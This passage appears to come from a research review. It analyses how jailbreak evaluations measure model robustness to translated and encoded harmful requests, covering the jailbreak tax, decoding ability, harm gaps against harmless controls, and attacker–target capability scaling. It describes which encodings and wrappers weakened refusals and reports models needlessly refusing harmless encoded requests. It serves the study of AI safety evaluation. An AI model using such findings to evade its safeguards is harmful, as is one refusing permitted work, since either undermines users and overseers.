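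Including several versions of one prompt can also distort conclusions about kinds of harm. Among the 100 highest values of τ, the researchers found that theft had the largest average, 4.02 across 18 entries. At least seven of those entries are versions of the car prompt. Without them, the average falls to about 2.1, below the averages for weapons and fraud. The finding that models have particular trouble with theft in other languages therefore depends largely on one prompt.

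Some accurate translations also had extreme values of τ. Native speakers examined 30 of them and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution that means little elsewhere. The researchers consider such mismatches a plausible cause of some outliers but not a general explanation. Language and category of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so most of it comes from particular prompts or is noise.

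### Predicting results left out of the fit

If the model has captured real regularities, it should predict results that the researchers left out when fitting it. They measured how well it did so with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen safe reply receives a higher predicted chance of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

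| Left out of the fit | Full model | Model without τ | Average for the prompt in that language | Average for the configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the results | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.701 |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| One whole model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 | 0.500 |

The full model does best when the missing results are scattered at random. This is the easiest of the three tests, because the remaining data usually include the same model's replies to the same prompt in the same language at another temperature. Still, removing τ lowers the AUC by about 0.05 in this test, so τ does carry useful information.

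When a whole language is missing, the full model still reaches 0.875, but the terms for that language contribute nothing because there is no data from which to estimate its γ, δ or τ. The version without τ does equally well. The result shows that robust configurations and difficult prompts tend to remain so in a new language, but not that the model has separated the effects of language correctly. The comparison also favors the model because the simple predictors do not include an obvious rival, each prompt's average safety in the other nine languages.

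When a whole family of language models is left out of the data, simple averages predict its results better than the item response model does. Each prompt's average result in each language, calculated from the other four families, gives an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.834 for the full item response model. The researchers explain that they cannot place a new family on the robustness scale without any results from it. They conclude that in this case the item response model is more useful for interpretation than for prediction.

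Moving part of γ into τ, or part of δ into γ, changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the AUC. An AUC of 0.94 therefore supports all of these equivalent explanations equally, and even perfect prediction would not show that the terms mean what their names suggest. The choice among the explanations depends on the anchors and priors.

### Sixteen models, not 61 independent test-takers

The 61 configurations are statistically equivalent to about 16 test-takers, one for each model, because changing a model's temperature barely changed its robustness. Two configurations of the same model differed by 0.044 in θ on average, whereas configurations of different models differed by 0.465 even when their overall unsafe rates were within one percentage point. The equivalent number may be lower than 16, since six of the models are versions of Google's Gemini and four are versions of Grok.

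Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, explain that querying one model repeatedly can reduce noise but does not add independent respondents, and that related models can also violate the assumption of independence. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that psychologists often have thousands of test-takers, whereas tests of language models tend to have many items and few models.

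Zhang and colleagues refitted with one configuration per model to check whether the extra ones had affected their findings. The rankings by θ were nearly identical, and the proportion of models that failed most in English hardly changed, so the extra configurations did not create the main results. But the full fit includes 2,475 values of τ for the non-anchor prompts, and each depends on how 16 models handled one prompt in one language. Estimates of τ from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.90, so the same models would probably give similar results again, but different models might not.

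The researchers' factor analysis supported using one θ for all 18 categories of harm, though it drew on the same 16 models.

### Comprehension and failure

The researchers included no separate measure of capability, so their results cannot show whether robustness rises, falls or changes direction as models improve.

These results bear on a narrower claim, that a given model fails more often in the languages it understands best. Differences in how readily Grok refuses explain its unsafe rates better than differences in comprehension, provided the judge was about equally accurate in each language. Grok's high unsafe rate in English fits the claim, but Grok showed almost as little confusion in Bengali, where its unsafe rate was little more than half as high. Among the low-resource languages, it failed most often where it showed the most confusion.

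This fits the two-step model, in which refusal accounts for almost all remaining variation once a model understands nearly every request. Grok appears to have reached that point in these languages, but GPT-4 in 2023 probably had not in Hmong or Guarani. Better comprehension may therefore still expose a model to attack in languages that current models understand poorly. The Grok audit probably could not test this, because even Javanese, its hardest case, was too easy for Grok.

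A stronger test would give the same models harmless questions in each language and compare their scores with θ + δ, their estimated robustness in that language. It would also need languages that some of the models can barely read. The two-step model predicts that robustness first falls and then recovers as scores on the harmless questions rise.

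## Encoded requests and the ability to decode them

Encodings are better than Grok's languages for testing what happens when a model struggles to read a disguised request, because most models can read some encodings and even the best cannot read others.

A model that receives an encoded request has to decode it, judge whether to answer and compose a reply, and some attacks also ask it to encode the reply. Even a model that reads the request correctly and agrees to answer may garble its reply while encoding it. If a willing model has a 90% chance of getting each of decoding, composing and encoding right, it gives a usable answer 73% of the time. At 99% for each, the figure rises to 97%.

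### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can therefore get past a refusal and still produce a poor answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work on StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, found that jailbreak techniques lowered models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so Nikolić and colleagues used harmless questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology questions, through either instructions or further training, and then applied eight jailbreaks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention dangerous subjects, so that the model's existing safety training led it to refuse. They defined the jailbreak tax as

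(baseline accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / baseline accuracy.

The baseline is the model's accuracy without the added refusals, and the jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered. A drop from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%.

One attack, in which another language model rewrites the request, lowered accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, while an attack based on worked examples lowered accuracy only slightly. This loss, called the jailbreak tax, often differed greatly between attacks with similar success rates. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%. The tax was about as high for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model as for the 8-billion-parameter one, which suggested that greater capability would not remove it.

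### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude models

In May 2026, four Anthropic researchers reported the opposite trend in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used encodings. They then tested five Claude models, one of them also at its maximum reasoning setting, by applying the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks.

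The wording around a question can affect the score, so the researchers tried ten prompting strategies for each combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak and kept the best result. They did the same for questions without a jailbreak. Choosing the best of ten after seeing the scores somewhat inflates the results in both conditions, and a real attacker would have no answer key for choosing among the strategies.

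The table gives average accuracy across the five benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. The relative loss is calculated like the jailbreak tax, but over every question, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

| Model | Plain questions | Under jailbreaks | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
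| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Most of the loss remaining at maximum thinking comes from one DNA-cloning benchmark, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. That benchmark appears to have only 33 questions, since its scores without a jailbreak move in steps of three percentage points. On the other four benchmarks, the loss averaged 3.5%.

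Guessing also hides part of the weaker models' difficulty. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a relative loss of 39%. But a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%, so Haiku 4.5 lost 64% of its advantage over guessing. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 8% of its advantage.

For jailbreaks without an encoding, the loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%. For complex encodings, it shrank more gradually, and a few encodings remained hard for every model. Better decoding probably explains part of the trend, since decoding success correlated with task accuracy (r = 0.793) in the researchers' audit. Opus 4.5 could decode four encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. The correlation does not prove that decoding alone caused the trend, because a model that decodes better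 also tends to be better at science.

Several differences could explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend. Their eight attacks included translation but no encodings, and the attacks that reduced accuracy most were ones that rewrote the question. A more capable target may be able to decode an encoded question completely, but it cannot recover the original if rewriting has garbled it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the rewriting attacks that reduced accuracy most included instructions to preserve the question's core information. The Llama models were also closer together in ability, at least on school mathematics, where their accuracy without an attack ranged only from 82% to 95%.

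### Accuracy measures understanding, not refusal

The Anthropic results show that more capable Claude models are better at understanding and answering questions posed through a jailbreak, but not that jailbreaks succeed more often on harmful requests. The models answered most of the benchmark questions correctly without a jailbreak, so jailbreaks had little refusal to overcome. In the two-step model, the study estimates the rising part of the curve, together with the usefulness of the answers, but barely measures the falling part.

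Differences in refusal could change which model gives more correct harmful answers. If harmful questions were as hard as the benchmark questions, and Haiku 4.5 answered 80% of the harmful questions it understood, it would give a correct harmful answer 33% of the time (0.408 × 0.80). Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking would do so 61% of the time if it also answered 80% of the questions it understood, but only 15% of the time if it answered 20% of them. The two models' rates would be equal if Opus answered about 43%. The study's data are compatible with all three cases.

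The researchers acknowledge that they measured the loss of capability separately from whether each jailbreak gets past safeguards, and assumed the losses would carry over to harmful questions. They recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks to degrade a model's answers when arguing that the model is safe. The results support this for the strongest models, because if one of them agrees to answer, its answer will usually be nearly as good as without the jailbreak.

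### Decoding rates and familiarity

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) measured how often models could decode 501 harmless texts in nine encodings. The table shows how often six models exactly decoded texts in the four simplest encodings after seeing one example of each. The column headings give each encoding's familiarity and how many times longer it made the text in tokens.

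| Model | Common, 2.5× | Less common, 2.4× | Common, 6.9× | Rare, 7.9× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 90% | 95% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 88% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 17% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 28% | 56% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 8% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

No model recovered more than 3% of texts in any of the five harder encodings. These models are now old, but the table shows that general capability is only a rough guide to whether a model can read a particular encoding. Gemini 1.5 Pro was broadly comparable to GPT-4o on general tests at the time, yet it decoded almost nothing. The small reasoning model o4-mini did far better than GPT-4o on the less common encoding.

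Exact recovery can also understate how well a model understands an encoded request. GPT-4o mini once decoded a medical sentence almost perfectly but wrote "patience" for "patients". A model that makes such an error in a harmful request may still understand what the user wants.

### Input length as a predictor of reading difficulty

To see whether length predicts difficulty, the Anthropic researchers counted the tokens that each jailbreak adds to the question. Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to have greater losses, with a rank correlation of ρ = 0.69 (1 would mean that the jailbreaks had the same order on both measures). The correlation was 0.85 on the graduate-level science questions and 0.41 on the cloning questions. Half the jailbreaks added more than about 16,000 tokens to a cloning question, so most inputs for those questions were already very long.

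If longer texts are harder to decode because they offer more chances for error, length should matter less for models that make fewer errors. The decoding benchmark's results support this prediction. When text length increased from at most 100 characters to about 300, the rate of exact recovery fell by 19 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 10 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

However, length reflects more than the difficulty of decoding. Among the nine jailbreaks that the Anthropic researchers classed as not using encodings, the correlation between added length and loss was 0.72, compared with 0.59 among the encodings. Long instructions or a long fictional setting may distract a model even when it has nothing to decode. Predicting reading difficulty from length alone would therefore overestimate it for a long persuasive request in plain English.

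Length also doesn't account for how familiar a model is with an encoding. GPT-4o recovered 86% of texts in a common encoding that made them 6.9 times as long, but 17% in a less common one that made them 2.4 times as long. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o recovered at most 36% of texts in an unusual variant of a well-known encoding, and two Llama models recovered none. The variant follows the same rule as the usual version and adds no letters. The prompts and texts differed from those in the other benchmark, so the comparison is rough, but length is unlikely to explain the lower score.

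The Anthropic researchers seem to disagree, concluding that the burden of decoding comes from the amount of encoded text rather than its unfamiliarity. Their evidence is that perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, did not predict the loss after they controlled for length. But perplexity does not measure familiarity. An obscure encoding that repeats a few symbols is easy to predict symbol by symbol, even if the model has never learned what the symbols mean. A better predictor of reading difficulty would combine length with an estimate of how often the encoding appears alongside its plain text in training data.

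### Studies that measure decoding and refusal together

If a model decodes harmful text less often than harmless text, it may be refusing. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) compared how often models exactly decoded each kind of text across the four simplest encodings. The rate fell from 71% for harmless texts to 46% for harmful instructions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 48% to 42% with GPT-4o, and from 36% to 19% with GPT-4o mini. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large decoded too little of either kind to show a difference. Among the other three models, the apparent tendency to refuse did not consistently rise or fall with decoding skill.

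Maskey and colleagues treat the whole fall as a safety effect, but the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest two kinds of behaviour. In one common encoding, its exact recovery fell from 99% to 64% and character-by-character similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.70, as outright refusals would produce. In the less common encoding, exact recovery fell almost as far, from 90% to 58%, but similarity fell only from 0.99 to 0.92, so the model was usually still decoding the harmful text, with small errors or changes. The models also only had to decode the instructions, and a model that agrees to do that might still refuse to carry them out.

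Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, found that one encoding nearly doubled attack success among requests the models understood, but made almost no difference across all requests. This fits the two-step model, in which an encoding makes a request less likely to be refused but also less likely to be understood. However, the more capable models probably understood a larger share of the encoded requests, so some of the difference may come from comparing different mixtures of models.

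### Why a model may not refuse what it can decode

Mismatched generalisation attributes such failures to missing safety training. Huang, Li and Tang (2024) offer a rival explanation in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*. They found that attack success peaked at intermediate encoding complexity and that this peak came at higher complexity for stronger models, although Gemini models showed no such peak. They suggest that decoding, composing an answer and recognising harm all draw on the same limited computation, so a demanding encoding leaves too little for the safety judgement.

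The two accounts differ most on encodings that a model reads easily. If capacity is the problem, the model should refuse those requests almost as reliably as plain ones, and refusal should improve as decoding does. If safety training is the problem, the model will keep answering them until its developers extend the training. In the two-step formula, the capacity account ties s, the capability needed for reliable refusal, to the reading difficulty d. An encoding two units harder to read would also be two units harder to refuse, so attack success would peak at a higher capability but reach the same maximum.

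Some of Anthropic's results fit the idea of limited capacity. The average relative loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. For the three most capable models, benchmarks that required more reasoning generally showed larger losses, and the two rankings matched closely. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear relationship, probably because it often failed at decoding before it could start reasoning. The researchers also cite a 2025 study in which models could translate an encoding accurately but struggled to reason in it. In a preliminary test, they gave research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that would not refuse them, and nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. But five benchmarks are very few for a ranking, and the researchers did not test the mechanism directly. All these results also concern the quality of answers, so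 they do not show that decoding makes a model worse at recognising harm.

A third possibility is that the model, which processes its input through a series of layers, recognises the harm too late to refuse. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) examined components that help trigger refusal in three small open models. Encoding harmful prompts weakened the internal signal of harm by 66% to 88%. In one model, the signal rose above its level for harmless prompts, but only in layers after the component that would have used it. Models this small often fail to decode prompts, so the study cannot rule out that they simply did not understand many of them.

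Maskey, Dras and Naseem provide evidence that GPT-4o, at least, could recognise the harm once it had the plain text. When they had the model check its own output for safety, exact recovery of harmful instructions fell from 42% to 6%, while recovery of harmless texts stayed at 48%. All three accounts can explain this result, because a separate check frees capacity, presents the text in the form that safety training covers, and happens after decoding.

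### Training that extends refusal to encoded text

Reasoning models can make a similar check before they answer, because they can write out the decoded request in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training models on the text of safety rules and teaching them to reason about those rules before they reply. The Decoder reports one of OpenAI's examples, in which a model decoded a request for help with illegal activity and then refused it, citing the rules that complying would break. A single conversation doesn't show how often models do this.

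In the two-step model, successful training of this kind lowers s and leaves d unchanged. If training lowered s to d, attack success would never rise above about 25%. A developer could get equally low attack success rates by training a model to refuse all encoded requests. Only tests with harmless encoded requests can distinguish the two kinds of training, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) finds that earlier work lacks such tests.

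## Encoded prompts tested with harmless requests as a control

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a September 2026 study of four open models, encoded harmless and harmful requests in the same way to test whether refusals depended on harm or only on the encoding.

The control takes little effort to run, but few papers include it. The researchers read eleven papers on attacks that transform a request's text, and only one reported how often models refuse harmless requests in the same form. Wei and colleagues tried a single harmless prompt in 2023.

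The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Tülu 3 8B and Mistral-7B. Each received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, so that the topic alone would not reveal which requests were harmful. Every request was presented in plain text, in encoded form, and in plain text inside the wrapper normally used for the encoded version. The wrapper is a short introduction telling the model that the request is encoded.

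### The harm gap

The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones. A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one has a gap of 100 percentage points. With equal numbers of each kind, a model handles (1 + gap)/2 of the requests correctly, with the gap written as a fraction. A gap of zero therefore means 50% correct, which a model could get by refusing every request or none.

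The table shows the main results, for an encoding called A here.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 92% | 10% | +82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen | 92% | 11% | +81 | 91% | 30% | +61 |
| Tülu | 95% | 16% | +79 | 93% | 48% | +45 |
| Mistral | 38% | 1% | +37 | 91% | 63% | +28 |

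Llama refused encoded harmless requests as often as encoded harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. It looks slightly more robust than the other models only if the harmless requests are ignored. Qwen refused eight fewer encoded harmful requests than Llama, but it kept most of the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests.

The spread between models on harmful requests shrank from 57 points in plain text to 8 under the encoding, which the researchers call a sevenfold compression. Percentages exaggerate the change because all four rates under the encoding are close to 100%. On the log-odds scale that IRT uses, the spread shrank only from 3.4 units to 2.3. Still, Llama's place at the top of that scale depends on a single request it did not refuse. Four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points on this test, so 8 points is a poor basis for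 a ranking. On harmless requests, the models differed by 69 points.

A harm gap can also shrink because a model stops refusing harmful requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether four commercial models would open a web page when a user asked them to. The models opened about 95% of pages for harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, which cut the gap from 56.5 points to 22.0. Llama's gap disappeared because it needlessly refused harmless requests, so studies need to report both refusal rates alongside the gap to show why it shrank.

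### Separating the wrapper from the encoding

An encoded request differs from a plain one in both its characters and its wrapper. Putting plain text inside the wrapper shows how much of the change comes from the wrapper alone. The researchers ran this comparison separately, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Gap in plain text | Gap with wrapper only | Gap with wrapper and encoding | Lost to wrapper | Lost to encoding |
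|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +83 | +16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
| Qwen | +82 | +80 | +55 | 2 | 25 |
| Tülu | +80 | +52 | +43 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral | +36 | +48 | +27 | −12 | 21 |

Without any encoding, the wrapper removed most of Llama's harm gap and raised its refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. The wrapper had little effect on Qwen, and the encoding caused nearly all of its loss. The encoding's effect on Tülu and the wrapper's effect on Mistral could both be due to chance.

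The split has two weaknesses. The wrapper contains a false statement when the text inside it is plain, and some models may have reacted to the contradiction. The experiment also did not include encoded text without a wrapper, so the last column shows the encoding's effect only when the wrapper is also present. Even so, difficulty with encoded text does not account for most of Llama's loss.

### Refusal by a model that cannot read the request

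The researchers also asked each model to decode the requests and restate them. With encoding A, all four models did this correctly for 88% to 98% of the requests. In a later check with four encodings, the models decoded harmful and harmless requests about equally well, and the rates differed by more than two points in only one of 16 cases. Unequal comprehension therefore does not explain the harm gaps.

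With another encoding, called B here, the decoding check changes how the results should be read. The last column gives the θ that a one-parameter IRT model would assign from the harmful requests alone, if all of them were equally difficult. (It adds half a request to each count, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise have an infinite θ.)

| Model | Decoded | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap | θ from harmful requests |
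|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 100% | 59% | 41% | +18 | 0.4 |
| Qwen | 100% | 86% | 9% | +77 | 1.8 |
| Tülu | 100% | 44% | 6% | +38 | −0.2 |
| Mistral | 0% | 100% | 100% | undefined | 5.3 |

Mistral could not read encoding B, and the judge counted all its replies as refusals. An IRT model would place it 3.5 units above Qwen, although in plain text it was by far the least likely of the four to refuse a harmful request. Mixing plain and encoded requests would make this error harder to see but would not remove it. Over 100 harmful requests of each kind, Mistral would have 138 safe responses and Tülu 139, so a one-parameter model would rate them almost equal, even though Tülu refused 95% of the plain-text requests and Mistral refused 38%.

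Adding harmless requests does not always show whether a model could read the prompts it refused. Llama under encoding A and Mistral under encoding B each refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, but Llama could read what it refused. Only the decoding check distinguishes the two cases. With its results, an analyst can mark the items Mistral could not read as missing instead of safe.

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) gives a starker example. It scored failed comprehension separately from safe responses in five small models. The table shows how often each model gave harmful help when requests were in plain text and when they were encoded, with 300 requests in each form.

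| Model | Harmful help, plain | Harmful help, encoded | Failed to understand, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 0.0% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

Only the model that understood the encoding best gave any harmful help under it. A safe-or-unsafe score would rank Mistral level with the safest models, although it had helped with nine in ten of the same requests in plain text. Across all five models, plain requests drew 343 harmful answers. When those requests were encoded, the models failed to understand 299 of them and responded safely to only 34. The exact split is uncertain because a human reviewer confirmed 19 of 29 labels of failed comprehension on the hardest kinds of text, and Maddula ran no harmless controls.

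*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which covers models that read images, calls refusals "blind" when they show no sign of understanding the danger. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) compared two such models with versions trained to reason, and found that attacks succeeded more often when the models understood the prompt better. Both results fit the rising side of the two-step curve.

### What the judge counted as a refusal

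*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* defines "refusal" unusually broadly. The researchers told their judge, a language model, to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. When they gave the judge 1,500 encoded texts with no reply attached, it labelled every one a refusal. They therefore recalculated each harm gap without the replies that repeated the request, and set aside any result that changed too much. Encoding A passed this check on all four models.

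Irrelevant replies still counted as refusals. Two language models from other developers reviewed a sample of the verdicts. One estimated that 49% of the "refusals" were repetitions or irrelevant text, and the other estimated 63%.

This definition probably explains an apparent conflict with *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026), which tested ten open models on Arabic and Hindi requests in Latin letters and on English requests with altered spelling. Refusals of harmful requests fell from over 90% in ordinary writing to 25.4%, 31.8% and 47.8%. Most of the lost refusals became off-topic text, which Bin Safi scored separately, and only 1.0% of all replies contained specific harmful content. Counting off-topic and unusable replies as refusals would raise the three rates to between 91% and 100%, about the same as the 91% to 99% for encoding A. The near-perfect refusal rates for encoded requests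 may therefore mostly reflect models failing to engage with the requests.

The four-model study lists twelve faults in its own methods, six of which made models look safer than they were. These six included the judge's treatment of repetition, a decoding rule so strict that it recorded 328 successful decodings as failures, and the lack of a plain-text baseline for the first weeks. One fault had the opposite effect. A separate judge of attack success flagged 61% to 70% of replies to plain harmless requests as jailbreaks, so the study reports no attack success rates. The researchers argue that errors that make models look safer last longer because nobody has a reason to look for a bug when no attack appears to have succeeded.

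### Changes during safety training

Tülu 3 has a released version from the end of each of three successive training stages: imitating example answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. All three started from the same pretrained model, so any differences between them come from this later training.

| | After examples | After preferences | After reinforcement learning |
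|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain: harmless refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plain: harm gap | +55 | +79 | +80 |
| Encoding A: harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Encoding A: harmless refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Encoding A: harm gap | +20 | +29 | +46 |

The harm gap under encoding A rose by 26 points (95% confidence interval 14 to 38). A test with only harmful requests would have missed this improvement, because refusals of those requests fell from 99 to 94, a change small enough to be chance. In an earlier analysis without plain-text results, the researchers had concluded that training was repairing the damage done by the encoding. They withdrew this claim when they found that the plain-text gap had grown by almost as much. The encoded gap was 35 points smaller than the plain-text gap at the start and 34 points smaller at the end, though the difference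 had widened to 50 points in between.

The gap widened entirely because the model answered more harmless requests, while it refused slightly fewer harmful ones. In the two-step formula, attack success depends only on the response to harmful requests, so these results are no evidence that training lowered s or made the model harder to jailbreak.

### How refusal depends on understanding

Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured understanding and refusal on the same requests, which shows how the two are related. They tested assistants designed for wearable cameras, pairing short first-person videos with 2,902 harmful requests in ordinary speech. In separate questions, they asked each model what the user wanted to do and what harm might follow. A request counted as understood only if the model identified the action correctly and scored at least three out of five on the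 question about harm.

Across nine models, the assistants refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. The rates calculated from the published shares for six of the models varied widely.

| Model | Understood | Refused if understood | Refused otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83% | 88% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48% | 63% | 30% |
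| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47% | 30% | 18% |
| Baichuan 1.5 | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| VITA-1.5 | 14% | 31% | 25% |

The pooled difference of 26 points overstates the effect of understanding. Muse Spark understood the most requests and also refused the most, whether it understood them or not, which raises the pooled refusal rate for understood requests. Within individual models, the difference averaged 16 points. Errors in judging whether a model understood a request probably make the difference look smaller than it is.

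Even at the pooled rates, VITA-1.5's refusals would rise only from about 28% to 46% if it understood as many requests as Muse Spark, which refused 84%. Most of the difference in refusals between the weakest and strongest models therefore comes from something other than understanding, and safety training is the obvious candidate.

"Understood" here includes recognising the harm, which the two-step model counts as part of refusal. An assistant can follow the wording of a request, miss the danger and give a harmful answer. Bin Safi measured understanding more narrowly, by having models pick a request's meaning from four similar options without writing a reply. Models refused 18.0% of the harmful requests whose meaning they could identify and 8.1% of the others. In both studies, models refused roughly twice as often when they understood the request, but still not reliably.

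The models Bin Safi tested refused far more often when asked to convert a Hindi request from Latin letters into its usual script and then answer their own version. For Gemma-3-4B, refusals rose from 34% to 86%. Without the conversion step, the models often failed to use what they could work out, so a separate decoding test can overstate how much a model understands while it is composing an answer. Dividing attack success by the decoding rate would then make the model look less willing to answer harmful requests than it is.

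Nawal and colleagues checked whether models of 3 to 14 billion parameters understood each request. In four languages with little training data, the models gave harmful answers to requests they understood about as often as in English (71.0%, compared with 67.9%). The rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% for requests they misunderstood. The models looked safer in these languages mainly because they misunderstood some requests.

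### Whether refusing all encoded text is a fault

Few people have a legitimate reason to send encoded requests, so a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse them all. The four-model study takes no position on this. If the only concern is attacks that use encoding A, Llama's 99% refusal rate is as good as the same rate achieved any other way.

However, the protection did not extend to encoding B. Llama could read both encodings, but its refusals of harmful requests dropped from 99% under A to 59% under B. Tülu's dropped from 93% to 44%. Qwen had the largest harm gap under A, and its refusals dropped only from 92% to 86%. Three models are too few to show that a large harm gap predicts robustness to a new encoding, particularly as Tülu's refusals fell more than Llama's despite its much larger gap. The results do show that a model's blanket refusal of one encoding is weak evidence of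 how it will respond to another.

The study is also limited because only one of the seven encodings tried, encoding A, passed every check on all four models, and because the researchers chose their thresholds using the same 200 requests that they report on. The models refused nearly all harmful requests, so the researchers could not tell whether the encoding had made the models alike or had only pushed all their refusal rates close to the maximum. A graded measure of refusal might distinguish between these explanations.

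The four models are also similar in size and far weaker than frontier models, which decode much more. Their results therefore cannot show how the harm gap changes with capability.

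## Attack success and the capability gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of capability than the four-model study by having language models attack one another. In each of more than 600 attacker-target pairs, the attacker tried to persuade the target to help with 50 harmful behaviours. It had up to 25 tries at each behaviour, and the best result counted. Each of the 29 targets faced about 20 attackers on average.

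More capable models were better attackers and were also harder to attack. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro. Attackers that did well on its social science questions tended to succeed more often, as one might expect when the attack relies on persuasion.

### The capability-gap formula

Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score),

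with scores written as fractions. For each target, they then fit a straight line:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b.

The logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, stretches differences near the top of the scale. A rise in MMLU-Pro score from 0.85 to 0.95, which removes two thirds of a model's errors, increases the logit by 1.21, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 increases it by 0.41.

The slope k sets how quickly success rises with the attacker's capability lead, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. Across the targets, the median k was 1.73 and the median b was −0.79. With those values, an attacker succeeds on 31% of behaviours against an equally capable target and needs a lead of 0.46 units to reach 50%. Each additional unit of lead multiplies the odds of success by 5.6.

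The table applies the median fit to an attacker with a score of 0.898, the figure the researchers use for a human. Against a target at 0.85, for example, the gap is 0.44 and logit(ASR) is 1.73 × 0.44 − 0.79 = −0.03, or an ASR of 49%.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.33 | 82% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 49% |
| 0.898 | 0.00 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |

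The formula depends only on the gap, so the predicted success rate doesn't change if attackers and targets improve by the same number of units. Robustness to a fixed attacker could therefore rise for years while the newest models remained just as vulnerable to one another.

### Benchmark scores in place of estimated positions

In the one-parameter item response model, the log-odds of a successful attack are the attack's strength minus the target's robustness. The median fit has the same form, with attack strength equal to 1.73 times the logit of the attacker's score and robustness equal to 0.79 plus 1.73 times the logit of the target's score.

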